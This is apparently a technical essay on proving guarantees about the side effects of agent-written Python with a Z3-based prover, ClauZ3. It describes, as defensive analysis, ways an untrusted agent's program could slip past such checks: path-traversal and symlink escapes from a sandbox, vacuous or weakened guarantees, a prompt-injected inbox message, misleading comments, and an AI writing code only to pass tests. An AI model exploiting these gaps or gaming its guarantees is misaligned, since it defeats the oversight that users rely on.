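extra = os.environ.get("CC_LIST", "").split(",")               # 6
for person in ["bob@example.com"] + extra:                     # 7
    send(person, body)
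```

| Lines | Problem | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | a `with` block, calls to a mail library, and environment variables, which are settings stored outside the program | call the trusted function `send_email`, which connects and logs in |
| 4 | a subprocess, meaning that the script starts another program | call a trusted function that reads the change log |
| 5 | an f-string, which is not on the list of accepted expressions | join two strings with + |
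| 6 | an environment variable with an unknown value | write the addresses out |
| 7 | a loop over a list of unknown length | loop over the written-out list |

The script also needs a `main` function, which is the one the prover analyses by default. If `CC_LIST` contains only Ann's address, the agent could write:

```python
@clauz3.guarantee(
    emails.only(["bob@example.com", "ann@example.com"]))
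def main() -> None:
    body = "Deploy notes:\n\n" + recent_commits(10)
    for addr in ["bob@example.com", "ann@example.com"]:
        send_email(addr, body)
```

`recent_commits` is an invented name for a trusted function that returns text. Version 0.2.1 includes a git tool that could be used for this. The proof does not depend on what the text contains, because the guarantee is only about the addresses.

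To satisfy the prover, the agent had to look up `CC_LIST`, so the user now sees Ann's address before deciding. But if somebody adds a third person to `CC_LIST` tomorrow, the agent has to write a new program and ask again.

The subprocess and the login are now inside trusted functions, where somebody still has to audit them. How much an agent can do in the subset therefore depends heavily on how many trusted functions it has. An agent with a good trusted function for each service it uses rarely needs `with` or a mail library.

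Rewriting does not always help. ClauZ3's documentation lists several kinds of task as beyond any practical static subset, including unbounded loops over data of unknown structure, calls to outside services without declared types, and database queries that a program generates as it runs. For these, the project suggests that the user may agree to rely on run-time checks instead.

### Other ways to prove things about Python

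Deal's own verifier uses the same method as ClauZ3 but proves conditions on a function's arguments and results instead of its side effects. It handles only functions and static methods with type annotations, and it sets a time limit for each proof because some formulas, such as `a ** x` with an unknown `x`, take too long. Nagini, a verifier from ETH Zurich, also works on Python with type annotations. It lets programmers write loop invariants and translates the program by fixed rules into Viper, a language designed for verification.

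Other projects use a language model to translate Python into a language that already has good verification tools. *TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4 to translate Python functions into WhyML, the language of the Why3 verification platform, and to write their specifications. If the proof fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to ten times. *LLM-Assisted Translation and Bounded Model Checking of Python Code* (Shivaji, Havelund and colleagues) uses a model to translate Python into C, then runs ESBMC, a bounded model checker, which examines every run up to a fixed number of steps. *VeriBench*, from Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, tests whether agents can translate Python into Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and prove useful theorems about the result.

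a3-python, the tool that Young and Bjørner describe, analyses Python without translating it into another programming language. It mainly looks for known kinds of crash, such as division by zero, and is not meant for general guarantees. One of its techniques is a barrier certificate, a function B of the program's state. B must be at least zero at the start and negative in every bad state, and no step of the program may take it from the first group to the second. "B is at least zero" is thus an invariant that excludes the crash.

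| Project | What a successful check establishes | Measured reach |
|---|---|---|
| Deal | a Python function meets its stated conditions | no benchmark, only the 1% estimate |
| Danial and Khan | a WhyML translation meets a specification that the model wrote | 9 of 10 functions |
| Shivaji and colleagues | a C translation has a bug, or has none within the step limit | 23 of 23 planted bugs, in programs of 15 to 50 lines |
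| Young and Bjørner | a particular crash cannot happen | 323 of 336 possible crashes ruled out, in four codebases |
| Stanford Trustworthy AI Research | a theorem holds for a Lean translation | 884 tasks; agents' theorems covered at most about 16% of the reference |

These results cannot be compared with one another, and most come from small tests. Danial and Khan's model needed 1.5 attempts on average for functions with only `if` statements, 4 for functions with `for` loops and 5.5 for functions with `while` loops. It never produced a proof for `bubble_sort`, a simple sorting routine. About half of its errors were mistakes about Why3's libraries, which a newer model or better instructions might fix.

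Every program in Shivaji and colleagues' test contained a bug, so the test does not measure how often the system raises false alarms. The model checker ESBMC found all 18 of the overflow and list-index bugs, while running the Python programs revealed only 3 of them. The other 5 bugs involved parallel threads, and a tool that monitored the running Python found them without using C.

Young and Bjørner tried a3-python on larger, real code. In the core of `requests`, a widely used library for web requests, it ruled out 179 of 183 possible crashes. Young and Bjørner credit barrier certificates with all 179, but the tool's output attributes only 19 to them, so earlier filtering removed the other 160. The remaining four crashes were real. For example, one function crashes when given a network address without a slash. Young and Bjørner did not report how many crashes a3-python missed.

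AI also wrote a3-python itself. Young and Bjørner saw the AI write just enough code to pass the unit tests, and they admit that the prototype contains shortcuts that would fail a code review. This weakens the tool's proofs, because the verifier is part of their trusted computing base. Young and Bjørner respond by testing the tool heavily and checking its output.

In Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's results, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 produced Lean files that always compiled, but their theorems covered only about 10% of what the human-reviewed reference required. A language model estimated this coverage, and in a separate audit a model's scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.61). The 10% figure is therefore approximate, but low enough that the conclusion does not depend on the exact number.

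### The translation gap

When a language model translates a Python program, the proof is about the translation, but the user still runs the Python. If the two behave differently, a property proved of the translation may not hold for the Python program.

One of Shivaji and colleagues' programs asserts that x² + y² never equals z² for whole numbers from 1 to 16,383. A test run of the Python version found no error, but ESBMC found the counterexample 6, 8, 10 in the C version. The two languages agree in this range because the largest possible sum, about 537 million, fits into an ordinary 32-bit C integer. They would disagree if the range included 65,536, because its square, 2³², becomes 0 in 32-bit arithmetic that wraps around. The C version would then report 65,536, 5 and 5 as a counterexample, since 0 + 25 = 25. These numbers are not a counterexample in Python, where integers grow as needed.

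A false alarm like this is easy to catch by running the original program on the same numbers. A translation that loses a bug is worse, because the prover then returns a proof and there are no numbers to test. For this reason, Shivaji and colleagues do not claim that their C code is equivalent to the Python, and they describe their method as bug hunting rather than verification.

Danial and Khan's results show how a translation can depart from the original program. Their `binary_search` function used Python's floating-point numbers. The model first failed to translate them, then tried real numbers, and finally switched to integers, which made the proof succeed. That proof does not cover a search for 0.5. For `sum_array`, the model replaced a loop with a recursive function on its tenth attempt. The new function may compute the same sum, but their system has no step that compares it with the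 Python. The system stops at the first version the prover accepts, which favours programs that are easy to prove over faithful ones. Danial and Khan treat the change of number type as a sign that the model is weak at translating types, not as a limit on what the proof means.

In Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's benchmark, people review the reference translations before they enter the dataset. The references also include a theorem that two versions of the program are equivalent, but both versions are in Lean. Confidence that the Lean matches the original Python still depends on the reviewers and on tests of particular inputs.

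ClauZ3 and Deal also translate Python, in their case into Z3 formulas, and their translators can be wrong, as the shared-list example shows. But they apply the same rules to every program, so a developer can fix a mistake once for all programs. A language model produces a new translation each time, and somebody would have to check each one. A comment written by the untrusted agent could also mislead the model, whereas a fixed translator ignores comments.

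The user can also avoid the gap by running the translation instead of the Python. With Dafny, which Kamran and colleagues used for their file-name task, the user can run the same program that was verified. The user then has to trust Dafny's compiler, but not the model that wrote the code.

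## Which guarantees about side effects can be proved?

The prover turns a program into a list of effect facts, and a guarantee is a claim about that list. The prover can check some guarantees one call at a time, while others depend on all the calls together. Harder guarantees need information that the list leaves out, and a few cannot be written as formulas.

### Five basic guarantees

Suppose the prover has recorded n calls to one trusted function. As before, cᵢ is the path condition of call i and aᵢ stands for its arguments. Write [cᵢ] for the number that is 1 if cᵢ is true and 0 if it is false, mᵢ for the amount of money in call i, and key(aᵢ) for the argument that must not repeat, such as the address. The five basic guarantees are:

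```
every effect satisfies P:    for every i:      if cᵢ then P(aᵢ)
no effect occurs:            for every i:      not cᵢ
at most k effects:           [c₁] + ... + [cₙ] ≤ k
total amount at most L:      [c₁]·m₁ + ... + [cₙ]·mₙ ≤ L
no two effects share a key:  for every i < j:  not (cᵢ and cⱼ and key(aᵢ) = key(aⱼ))
```

Their names in ClauZ3 are `all`, `empty`, `count`, `sum` and `distinct`. Whoever writes the trusted layer builds the contract vocabulary from them. For example, `only` uses `all`, and `max_spend` uses `sum`.

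`all` is the easiest to check because a single call is enough to violate it, so the solver can examine each call separately. *Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026) describes such a check as set inclusion. In its example, a car dealer's agent must not sell a car below its floor price. The agent's program defines a table of possible sales, the dealer's rules define a table of permitted sales, and the program is safe if every row of its table is also in the dealer's. `empty` is the case in which the rules permit nothing.

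In ClauZ3, the condition P can only compare values, look them up in a list, add and subtract, measure the length of a text, and test how a text begins or ends. These operations are enough to express "emails only people at example.com" as `endswith("@example.com")`. Without the @ sign, the condition would also accept bob@notexample.com.

To check `count`, the solver has to consider the path conditions together:

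```python
if errors > 100:
    send_email("bob@example.com", "Release halted")
if errors == 0:
    send_email("bob@example.com", "Release finished")
```

This program contains two calls that send email, but it sends at most one email per run. Sending two would require `errors` to be both above 100 and equal to 0 in the same run, so Z3 returns "unsat". The program therefore also never emails the same address twice in a run.

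`distinct` compares every pair of calls, so n calls require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for ten calls and 4,950 for a hundred. Most are trivial if the program writes its addresses out in full. Because `distinct` compares addresses rather than people, a program can satisfy it and still email Bob at both his work and home addresses.

Proving a cap on total withdrawals requires arithmetic. If the cap is 5 and a program withdraws 2 and then 3, the prover checks whether 2 + 3 > 5. This is false, so the prover accepts the program. It rejects the earlier program, which withdraws 2 and then 4, because 2 + 4 > 5. Neither of those withdrawals exceeds the cap by itself, so Meijer's table of permitted actions would have to list combinations of withdrawals.

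The solver handles the arithmetic easily as long as the program only adds and subtracts unknown amounts. If the program pays `price * quantity` and both are unknown, Z3 may fail to reach an answer, because no method can settle every formula that multiplies unknown whole numbers. An `if` before the call that checks the product against the cap solves the problem, as an `if` did for the hard equation in `notify`.

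Predicates can also filter the list before counting, so "Bob gets at most two emails" counts only calls addressed to Bob. A predicate can set a minimum, such as `Email.count() >= 1`, and a program that sends nothing then fails the proof. A safety property could not require an email this way. The guarantee covers only runs that finish, so it does not ensure that an email is sent if the network fails before the program reaches the call.

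`shares_value`, which ClauZ3 offers for guarantees such as "Bob and Ann receive the same message", is weaker than its description suggests:

```
for some i and j:  cᵢ and cⱼ
                   and addressᵢ = Bob's and addressⱼ = Ann's
                   and messageᵢ = messageⱼ
```

This formula requires only one matching pair of messages, so a program that sends "Deploy finished" to both recipients and then sends a correction only to Ann also satisfies it.

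### Rows that nobody has read yet

A newsletter program does not know its recipients until it queries the database, so its guarantee cannot list them. ClauZ3's *Email-from-DB example* shows what the agent can guarantee instead. This is a slightly changed version:

```python
@clauz3.guarantee(contracts.count_at_most(100))
@clauz3.guarantee(contracts.addresses_from(UserRow, "email"))
def main() -> None:
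    news = "Version 2 is ready"
    for user in db_query("users", where={"consented": True}):
        send_email(user.email, news)
```

`addresses_from` requires every address to come from the `email` column of a row that the query returned. The prover checks that each address has the form "the email field of row i", so it rejects a program that hard-codes an address, even if that address is in the database. The limit of 100 emails follows from the postcondition of `db_query` that it returns at most 100 rows.

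Neither guarantee covers consent. If the agent left out the `where` filter, both would still hold, and the newsletter would also go to people who had not consented. The example's contract vocabulary has a predicate for this, `only_where({"consented": True})`, which requires every query to use exactly that filter. The user still has to trust that `db_query` applies the filter correctly.

Some guarantees need further assumptions about the data. Two rows might contain the same address, so a proof that nobody gets the newsletter twice needs the assumption that every address in the column is different. Z3 may not apply such an assumption to the rows the proof needs. Microsoft's guide to Z3 includes an example in which the solver misses a contradiction because it never applies a "for every" statement to the right value.

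ClauZ3 doesn't support totals over unread rows, because the prover cannot write out a sum with an unknown number of terms. But the agent could state two separate guarantees, for example that the program makes at most 100 payments and that each is at most $5, and the user could multiply these limits to get a maximum total of $500.

### Deleting two files and nothing else

Users also care about what a program leaves alone. Meijer, in *Guardians of the Agents*, imagines a user who asks for the files foo.txt and bar.txt to be deleted. The obvious specification describes the disk after the run:

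```
foo.txt is gone  and  bar.txt is gone
```

The agent has a `delete_file` tool that accepts patterns, so `delete_file("*.txt")` deletes every file whose name ends in .txt. This one call satisfies the specification, but it also deletes the user's other text files. The specification lacks a frame condition, a statement of what an action leaves unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the underlying difficulty in 1969 as the frame problem. A full description of an action has to cover both the few things it changes and the countless others it leaves alone.

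Meijer's remedy is a frame condition on the tool: `delete_file` leaves every file that does not match its pattern as it was. He concludes that the prover would then reject the `*.txt` program. However, the condition as he wrote it isn't enough. Suppose the folder also contains notes.txt. That file matches `*.txt`, so the tool may delete it, and the specification of the task still mentions only foo.txt and bar.txt. The task needs a frame condition of its own:

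```
for every file f other than foo.txt and bar.txt:
    f exists after the run if and only if f existed before it
```

Now notes.txt is a counterexample. Meijer's condition on the tool is still useful, because without it the prover could not accept a good program. For example, a program that deletes foo.txt and then bar.txt leaves notes.txt unchanged only if deleting one file does not affect the others.

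ClauZ3 avoids most of this by describing calls instead of the disk. As *Background And Related Work* points out, an effect that is not on the prover's list does not happen, so a limit on the listed effects is also a frame condition. ClauZ3's file tool cannot delete anything, but for a trusted layer that could, the predicate would be short:

```python
@contract
def only_delete(paths: list[str]) -> ContractSpec:
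    return Delete.all(lambda e: e.path in paths)
```

The prover would reject `delete_file("*.txt")` under the guarantee `only_delete(["foo.txt", "bar.txt"])` because the string `*.txt` is not in the list. This check needs no formula about other files the pattern matches, such as notes.txt.

A proof covers only the effects that the prover tracks. The `write_file` function in ClauZ3's *filesystem* tool creates any missing parent folders for the new file, but the prover records a single write, so a program that creates one file and five folders satisfies `writes_at_most(1)`. ClauZ3 also finds writes by looking for trusted functions marked `write`. If the author of another tool forgot to mark a function that saves files, a program that calls it could still satisfy `read_only()`.

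### A path that starts in a folder and leads out of it

ClauZ3's file tool has a predicate for keeping a program inside a sandbox, a folder that the program is allowed to change. The documentation describes `only_write_under("/repo/build")` as a guarantee that every write has a path under that folder. The predicate itself checks only how the text of the path begins:

```python
return Write.all(lambda e: e.path.startswith(root))
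```

The text of a path and the place it leads to can differ:

| Path in the program | Starts with `/repo/build`? | File that the program writes | Inside the folder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/repo/build/app.txt` | yes | `/repo/build/app.txt` | yes |
| `/repo/build-tools/run.sh` | yes | `/repo/build-tools/run.sh` | no |
| `/repo/build/../../etc/passwd` | yes | `/etc/passwd` | no |
| `/repo/build/latest/app.txt`, where `latest` is a link to `/home/user` | yes | `/home/user/app.txt` | no |

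In a path, `..` means the parent folder. The third path enters `/repo/build`, goes up twice to the top of the disk, and then down to a system file. According to the documentation, a write to `/etc/passwd` would fail the proof, and a write that names the file directly would. But judging by the tool's source code, the prover would accept the third path, because the only precondition of `write_file` is that the path is not empty. The function passes the path to the operating system without checking where it leads, so the program could overwrite the file if it runs with enough permissions.

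The author of the trusted layer can fix the second and third rows. Writing the folder as `/repo/build/`, with a trailing slash, excludes `/repo/build-tools`. A precondition that forbids `..` in the path excludes the detour, and ClauZ3 supports that kind of text test. The precondition would also reject a harmless file called `notes..txt`, but the agent can easily rename it.

Predicates that forbid a folder are harder to fix. `never_read_under("/home/user/.ssh")` is meant to protect the user's login keys, but the same file can have many paths. A single dot means the current folder, so `/home/user/./.ssh/id_rsa` leads to a key without starting with the forbidden text. Listing the folders that a program may read is safer.

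No test on the path's text can handle the last row, because `latest` is a symbolic link, an entry on the disk that redirects to another place, and nothing in the path shows where it leads. *Where Do You Want to Go Today?* describes attacks that use such links. In one classic case, an attacker puts a link in the folder where a mail program with higher privileges delivers messages.

Checking the disk for links during the proof would not be enough either. The Go programming language's blog warns that an attacker can create a link after a program checks for one but before it opens the file. With ClauZ3, that gap includes the time the user takes to approve the request.

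The trusted function therefore has to check the file's actual location when it opens the file. The agent product OpenClaw does this by opening files through a handle to a trusted folder instead of relying on `startsWith`, and it can also refuse links. If ClauZ3's `write_file` worked this way, the guarantee could mean what users expect. The prover would check the text of the path, and the function would stop the program if the path led out of the folder.

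### What is true when the program ends

The basic guarantees treat the effect facts as an unordered list. ClauZ3's *Fluents (stateful contracts)* shows why order sometimes matters. A program that unlocks the front door and then locks it produces the same two facts as one that locks it and then unlocks it. Only the first leaves the door locked, but counting the calls cannot distinguish the two programs.

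A fluent is a named value that can change during a run. The author of the trusted layer declares its initial value and how each trusted function changes it. Without the other decorators, the door example looks like this:

```python
DoorLocked = fluent("door_locked", key=str, value=bool, initial=True)

@effect(lambda door: DoorLocked.set(door, False))
def unlock_door(door: str) -> None: ...

@effect(lambda door: DoorLocked.set(door, True))
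def lock_door(door: str) -> None: ...
```

The prover then goes through the calls in program order. Write Dᵢ(d) for whether door d is locked after call i:

```
D₀(d) = true
Dᵢ(d) = the new value  if cᵢ and call i names door d
        Dᵢ₋₁(d)        otherwise
```

The "otherwise" line is a frame condition, because a call that does not name a door leaves that door as it was.

Suppose an agent's program unlocks the front door, then locks it again only if `alarm_ready` is true:

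```
after unlock_door("front"):  D₁(front) = false
after lock_door("front"):    D₂(front) = true   if alarm_ready

false  otherwise
```

The guarantee "every door is locked at the end" requires D₂(d) to be true for every door. Z3 finds the counterexample `alarm_ready = false`, and the prover rejects the program. If the program always locked the door again, the guarantee would hold even though the door was open for a while.

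The declaration sets every door's initial value to locked, which is an assumption about the house. If the back door was already unlocked, a program that does nothing would still pass.

ClauZ3 rejects fluent guarantees for programs with side effects inside a loop over database rows, because one fact then represents many calls and the prover cannot determine which came last. ClauZ3's *Fluents*, a page on remaining work, suggests allowing changes whose order doesn't matter, such as adding items to a set.

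Fluents describe how things end, but "every transfer comes after an approval" is about order during the run. The formula for it is simple:

```
for every transfer j:  if cⱼ then cᵢ for some approval i that comes before j
```

Z3 could check a guarantee about the order of calls as easily as the basic guarantees, but ClauZ3 cannot express one because its predicates cannot refer to a call's position. ClauZ3's *Guardians Synergies* lists this as a gap and notes that Guardians, the open-source implementation of Meijer's proposal, already supports such rules.

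### Where a value came from

A user may also want to know what ends up in an email. In Meijer's main example, a user asks for a summary of their inbox, and one message contains hidden instructions to send the summary to an outside address. `emails.only` stops this if the outside address is not on the list of allowed recipients. It doesn't stop the program from sending private content to an allowed recipient, such as a login key to Bob.

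An effect fact in ClauZ3 contains the value of the message but does not record its origin. Taint tracking, also called provenance tracking, adds that record. It attaches a label to every value from a sensitive source, such as `fetch_mail`, and copies the label whenever the program computes a new value from a labelled one:

```
mail = fetch_mail()             label: mail
text = "Summary: " + mail       label: mail
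send_email("bob@example.com", text)
```

The guarantee "no email contains anything from the inbox" is then another `all` formula, which requires that no reachable call to `send_email` has a message labeled `mail`. The check takes little compute, but the prover needs a rule for how every operation in the supported part of Python passes labels on. It also needs exceptions, so that when a trusted function removes private details from a message, its result loses the label.

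Until ClauZ3 has such labels, a combination of other guarantees can sometimes replace them. If a program reads files only under `/repo/docs/` and emails only Bob, it cannot send Bob a key from `~/.ssh`, provided the path check is sound and no other trusted function reads the key. This combination is not enough when the program has a good reason to handle the secret. For example, a program that has to read the inbox and also email Bob needs tracking of where the inbox data goes.

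Labels also miss some leaks:

```python
if key.startswith("A"):
    send_email("bob@example.com", "yes")
else:
    send_email("bob@example.com", "no")
```

Neither message is computed from the key, so neither gets a label. But Bob can now tell whether the key starts with "A". In *Explicit Secrecy*, Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues use the term "explicit flows" for the flows that taint tracking follows. This leak is implicit, because the information travels through the choice of branch.

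### Secrets that show only when two runs are compared

A property called noninterference would rule out the implicit leak. It requires that changing only the secret never changes the program's side effects. Guarantees like the ones above cannot express it, because a program satisfies them if each of its runs is acceptable on its own.

A program that always emails "yes" reveals nothing about the key, and neither does one that always emails "no". The guarantee therefore has to accept a run that sends either word, whatever the key is. Every run of the leaking program sends one of those two words, so the guarantee accepts the leaking program too.

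A prover can get around this by comparing two runs in one formula. Write s and t for two possible keys, and x for everything else that the program depends on:

```
guarantee:  for all x, s and t:   effects(x, s) = effects(x, t)
violation:  for some x, s and t:  effects(x, s) ≠ effects(x, t)
```

For the program above, Z3 could find one key that starts with A and one that starts with B. The program sends "yes" for the first and "no" for the second, which is a violation. The formula for this check is about twice as large because it contains two copies of the program. ClauZ3 has no predicate of this kind.

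Another test takes less computation and needs only one copy of the program. If the key appears in no argument and no path condition, the side effects cannot depend on it. This test is sound, but it needlessly rejects programs that branch on the key and send the same message either way.

Noninterference is also stricter than most users want. The program that pays a card bill violates it if the balance is secret, because the payment depends on the balance. In practice, somebody has to decide which leaks are acceptable. Comparing side effects also doesn't reveal leaks through timing, such as how long a program takes to send an email.

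### Questions that no solver can settle

No general formula expresses that an email is not misleading. A prover could check a narrow part of this, such as whether the program sends the text "Deploy finished" only if a trusted function has reported a successful release. But "no errors reported" can be true and still mislead Bob if error reporting was switched off. Whether Bob is misled depends on what he already knows and what he will conclude. The user could have a language model judge the email, but would then have to trust the model.

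A prover also cannot establish that an outside service works as specified. It can show that a program calls `withdraw("card", 310)` once, but the bank might still charge a fee or process the payment twice, and Bob's mail server might forward his email to Ann. A faster solver would not help, because the program contains no information about what these services do. Whoever writes the trusted layer can add an assumption, such as "the bank pays exactly this amount", but the guarantee then holds only if the bank does so.

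| Property | Example | Provable? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every effect satisfies a condition | emails only Bob | yes | one check per call |
| No effect occurs | sends no email | yes | one check per call |
| At most k effects | emails Bob at most twice | yes | all path conditions in one formula |
| Total below a limit | withdraws at most $5 | yes, but multiplying unknowns may defeat the solver | arithmetic over all calls |
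| No shared key | emails no address twice | yes | n(n − 1)/2 comparisons |
| Facts about unread rows | every recipient comes from the `email` column | yes, but ClauZ3 does not support totals | trusted assumptions about the database |
| Nothing else changes | deletes only foo.txt and bar.txt | yes, for tracked effects | trusted functions without unrecorded effects |
| Location of a file | writes only inside the sandbox | not from the path alone | a check when the trusted function opens the file |
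| Final state | every door is locked at the end | yes, except with effects in loops over rows | a rule for each trusted function and a correct initial state |
| Order of effects | approval before every transfer | in principle, but not in ClauZ3 | predicates that can refer to positions |
| Origin of data | no inbox content in outgoing email | in principle, but not in ClauZ3 | labels on every value; implicit leaks remain |
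| Noninterference | emails do not depend on the login key | in principle, but not in ClauZ3 | two copies of the program in one formula |
| Meaning of a message | the email is not misleading | no | human judgement |
| Conduct of an outside service | the bank pays exactly once | no | trust in the service |

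## How can a proved guarantee say nothing, and how is that detected?

A prover accepts a guarantee when no run of the program can violate it. This can happen because the program behaves well, but also because the guarantee rules out no behaviour or because the prover's assumptions cannot all be true. In the last two cases the guarantee is vacuous, and proving it gives the user no information about how the program behaves. A guarantee can also be weak, meaning that it rules out some behaviour but still permits behaviour the user would reject.

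In ClauZ3, the agent chooses the guarantee, and weaker guarantees are easier to prove. Even an agent without bad intentions can end up with an empty guarantee, because weakening the claim may be the quickest repair after a few failed proofs.

### Six guarantees that promise too little

Each of these one-line programs satisfies its guarantee:

| Problem | Program | Guarantee | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
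| Null guarantee | `send_email("ann@example.com", key)` | `emails.no_guarantees()` | it means "true" |
| Claim that no program could violate | `write_file("/etc/passwd", "")` | `only_write_under("")` | every path starts with the empty text |
| Contradictory assumptions | `withdraw("card", balance("card") + 9000)` | `bank.max_spend(500)` | the trusted layer describes an impossible balance |
| Effect never reached | `if 1 > 2: send_email("bob@example.com", "Done")` | `emails.only(["bob@example.com"])` | the program sends no email |
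| Loose bound | `withdraw("card", 5)` | `bank.max_spend(1000000)` | 5 is less than a million |
| Wrong domain | `withdraw("savings", 9000)` | `emails.none()` | the program sends no email |

The null guarantee is equivalent to no guarantee, but it is the most transparent of the six because the agent openly declares that it promises nothing. ClauZ3's FAQ describes this as weakness that is allowed but not silent.

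`only_write_under("")` is worse because it looks like a restriction but allows writes to any path. ClauZ3's rule that arguments must be literal values doesn't prevent this, because the empty string is a literal value. `only_write_under("/")` is nearly as permissive, because every full path starts with a slash.

Contradictory assumptions are dangerous because anything follows from them. Suppose the author of the bank layer writes the postcondition that a balance is at least zero. A colleague, whose bank reports debts as negative numbers, later adds that it is below zero. For the program in the table, with b for the balance, a violation would have to satisfy:

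```
b ≥ 0  and  b < 0  and  b + 9000 > 500
```

No number satisfies the first two conditions, so Z3 returns "unsat" and the prover accepts the program. It would also accept `max_spend(0)`. In this case ClauZ3 would still stop the program before it withdrew anything, because Deal also checks postconditions at run time and every real balance violates one of the two. Assumptions that exist only in the prover's model get no run-time check. A contradictory precondition instead makes the prover reject every program that can reach the call, because the caller has to prove the precondition.

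An effect that is never reached does no harm by itself, but a user who approves "emails only Bob" probably expects Bob to get an email, and the program in the table will never send one. ClauZ3's *Coverage policies* notes that most of the basic guarantees are vacuously true when the list of effect facts is empty. The exceptions require something to happen, such as a minimum number of emails being sent.

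The last two guarantees in the table are weak rather than vacuous. `max_spend(1000000)` would stop a program that spent two million, and `emails.none()` would stop any program that sent mail, but neither restricts what the user is likely to worry about.

### What chip designers found in the 1990s

Hardware engineers ran into this problem long before it arose with AI agents. They used model checking, which checks whether a specification holds in every state a circuit can reach. In 1997, Beer and colleagues reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first formal verification runs of a new hardware design. Ball and Kupferman's *Vacuity in Testing* quotes a further claim by Beer's group that vacuous passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, its specification or its environment.

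The 20% figure summarizes one team's experience, not a controlled count, and "always" has proved too strong. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which engineers did not consider every vacuity a problem. Users may then wait a long time for results that don't interest them.

Ball and Kupferman's example is the specification "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A circuit in which nothing ever sends a request satisfies it, even if the reason is a broken request line.

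The standard test is to replace one part of the specification with something harder to satisfy, then run the model checker again. If the circuit still passes, the replaced part played no role in the original result. For this specification there are two replacements to try:

```
original:                  every request is eventually followed by a grant
"grant" becomes false:     no request ever happens
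"request" becomes true:    at every moment, a grant will eventually follow
```

The first replacement turns "a grant" into something that never occurs, so only a circuit without requests can pass. The second removes the condition, so a circuit passes if it keeps issuing grants, with or without requests. Replacing a part with false makes the guarantee harder to satisfy if the part has an even number of negations in front of it. If the number is odd, replacing the part with true does this. "If request, then grant" means "not request, or grant", so "request" has one negation in front of it and becomes true.

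As an illustration, the same test works on the guarantee `emails.only(L)`, with cᵢ for a call's path condition and aᵢ for its address, as before:

```
original:                      for every call i,  if cᵢ then aᵢ is in L
"aᵢ is in L" becomes false:    for every call i,  not cᵢ
"cᵢ" becomes true:             for every call i,  aᵢ is in L
```

The second line is the guarantee `emails.none()`. If the prover accepts a program under both `emails.only(["bob@example.com"])` and `emails.none()`, the first proof did not depend on Bob's address.

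The third line is less useful. It holds for any program that emails Bob on every run, because the path condition of that call was already "true". Under a literal reading of the classical definition, this good program passes vacuously. An agent's user would want the `none()` test but could do without the other.

### Specifications that are empty in every system

The replacement test needs a program or circuit to run on. In *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues examine the specification alone. They call a specification inherently vacuous if one of its parts can be replaced with the most demanding alternative without changing what the specification means. They prove that this happens exactly when every system that satisfies the specification does so vacuously, so one check of the specification determines whether that is true of all such systems.

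A tautology, a statement true in every case, is the extreme example of an empty guarantee. Fisman and colleagues imagine a novice who wants to specify that an error signal, once on, stays on forever. The novice instead writes a formula that means "if the error signal is on, it stays on until the error signal is on", which every circuit satisfies.

Other cases are harder to see, such as "when the system is busy, a grant eventually follows, and when it is not busy, a grant eventually follows". The busy condition adds nothing, but this may go unnoticed if different engineers wrote the two halves.

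The framework also covers replacing a part with something weaker, which exposes redundant parts. Fisman and colleagues cite an experiment on a real hardware block in which 9 of 17 formulas were redundant.

ClauZ3's documentation also contains a small example. Users can write an approval policy, a set of rules that decide routine requests automatically. A sample rule in *Approval policies* approves an email program if the prover can establish that it emails only Bob and Ann, emails no address twice, and sends at most ten emails.

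According to the documentation, the list of permitted addresses is unsafe on its own because a program could email one of them ten thousand times, and the other two claims prevent this. But the last claim is redundant, because if only two addresses are permitted and neither may appear twice, the program can send at most two emails.

The redundancy is harmless here and may be deliberate, since the limit of ten will begin to matter if somebody later adds fifty addresses to the list. Fisman and colleagues similarly say of their own examples that a designer may have good reasons to keep a redundant formula but should know that it is redundant.

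The author of a trusted layer could run checks like these on the contract vocabulary before any agent uses it. ClauZ3 lists tests for contradiction, redundancy and entailment between policies as future work.

### Testing the assumptions and the claim

The card-bill program is a good test case for the other detection methods. It looks up the balance `owed`, written b below, and pays b or $500, whichever is smaller. Its guarantee is `max_spend(500)`, and the trusted layer assumes b ≥ 0. The results below are illustrations calculated by hand, not output from ClauZ3.

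To expose contradictory assumptions, ask the prover to prove "false". The program and the assumptions stay as they are, but a claim that is never true takes the place of the guarantee. If the assumptions are consistent, the prover must fail, because any possible run is a counterexample:

```
consistent assumptions:     b ≥ 0                sat, for example b = 0
contradictory assumptions:  b ≥ 0  and  b < 0    unsat
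```

The warning sign is "unsat", which means that no run is possible under these assumptions, so the prover would accept any guarantee. Many solvers can then return an unsat core, a subset of the constraints that is contradictory on its own. Here the core would be the two statements about b. In a large trusted layer, the core may also include assumptions that don't contribute to the contradiction, because it is not guaranteed to be as small as possible, according to *SMT Solver Outputs*, from the documentation of another SMT solver, cvc5.

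This test only establishes that some run exists. It doesn't establish that any run makes a payment. Suppose the agent had put `if owed < 0:` in front of the withdrawal by mistake. The assumption b ≥ 0 is still satisfiable, so the attempt to prove "false" fails as it should. But to reach the payment, a run would need:

```
b ≥ 0  and  b < 0
```

If no payment call can ever run, the total is always 0 and the $500 cap holds, but the bill is never paid. A reachability check detects this by combining each call's path condition with the assumptions and using Z3 to search for a solution. If there is none, the call is unreachable. The guarantee is vacuous if every call is unreachable, but one unreachable call among several may be a sensible precaution that this program doesn't need.

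A claim that no program could violate requires a different test, which leaves the program out. The solver may invent any calls it likes, as long as they satisfy the preconditions, and looks for a list of calls that violates the guarantee. With m₁ for the amount of one invented withdrawal:

```
max_spend(500):             m₁ ≥ 0  and  m₁ > 500     sat, for example m₁ = 501
no_guarantees():            m₁ ≥ 0  and  not true     unsat
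"no amount is negative":    m₁ ≥ 0  and  m₁ < 0       unsat
```

The last guarantee adds nothing, even though it looks like a real promise. The precondition of `withdraw` already forbids negative amounts in every program the prover accepts.

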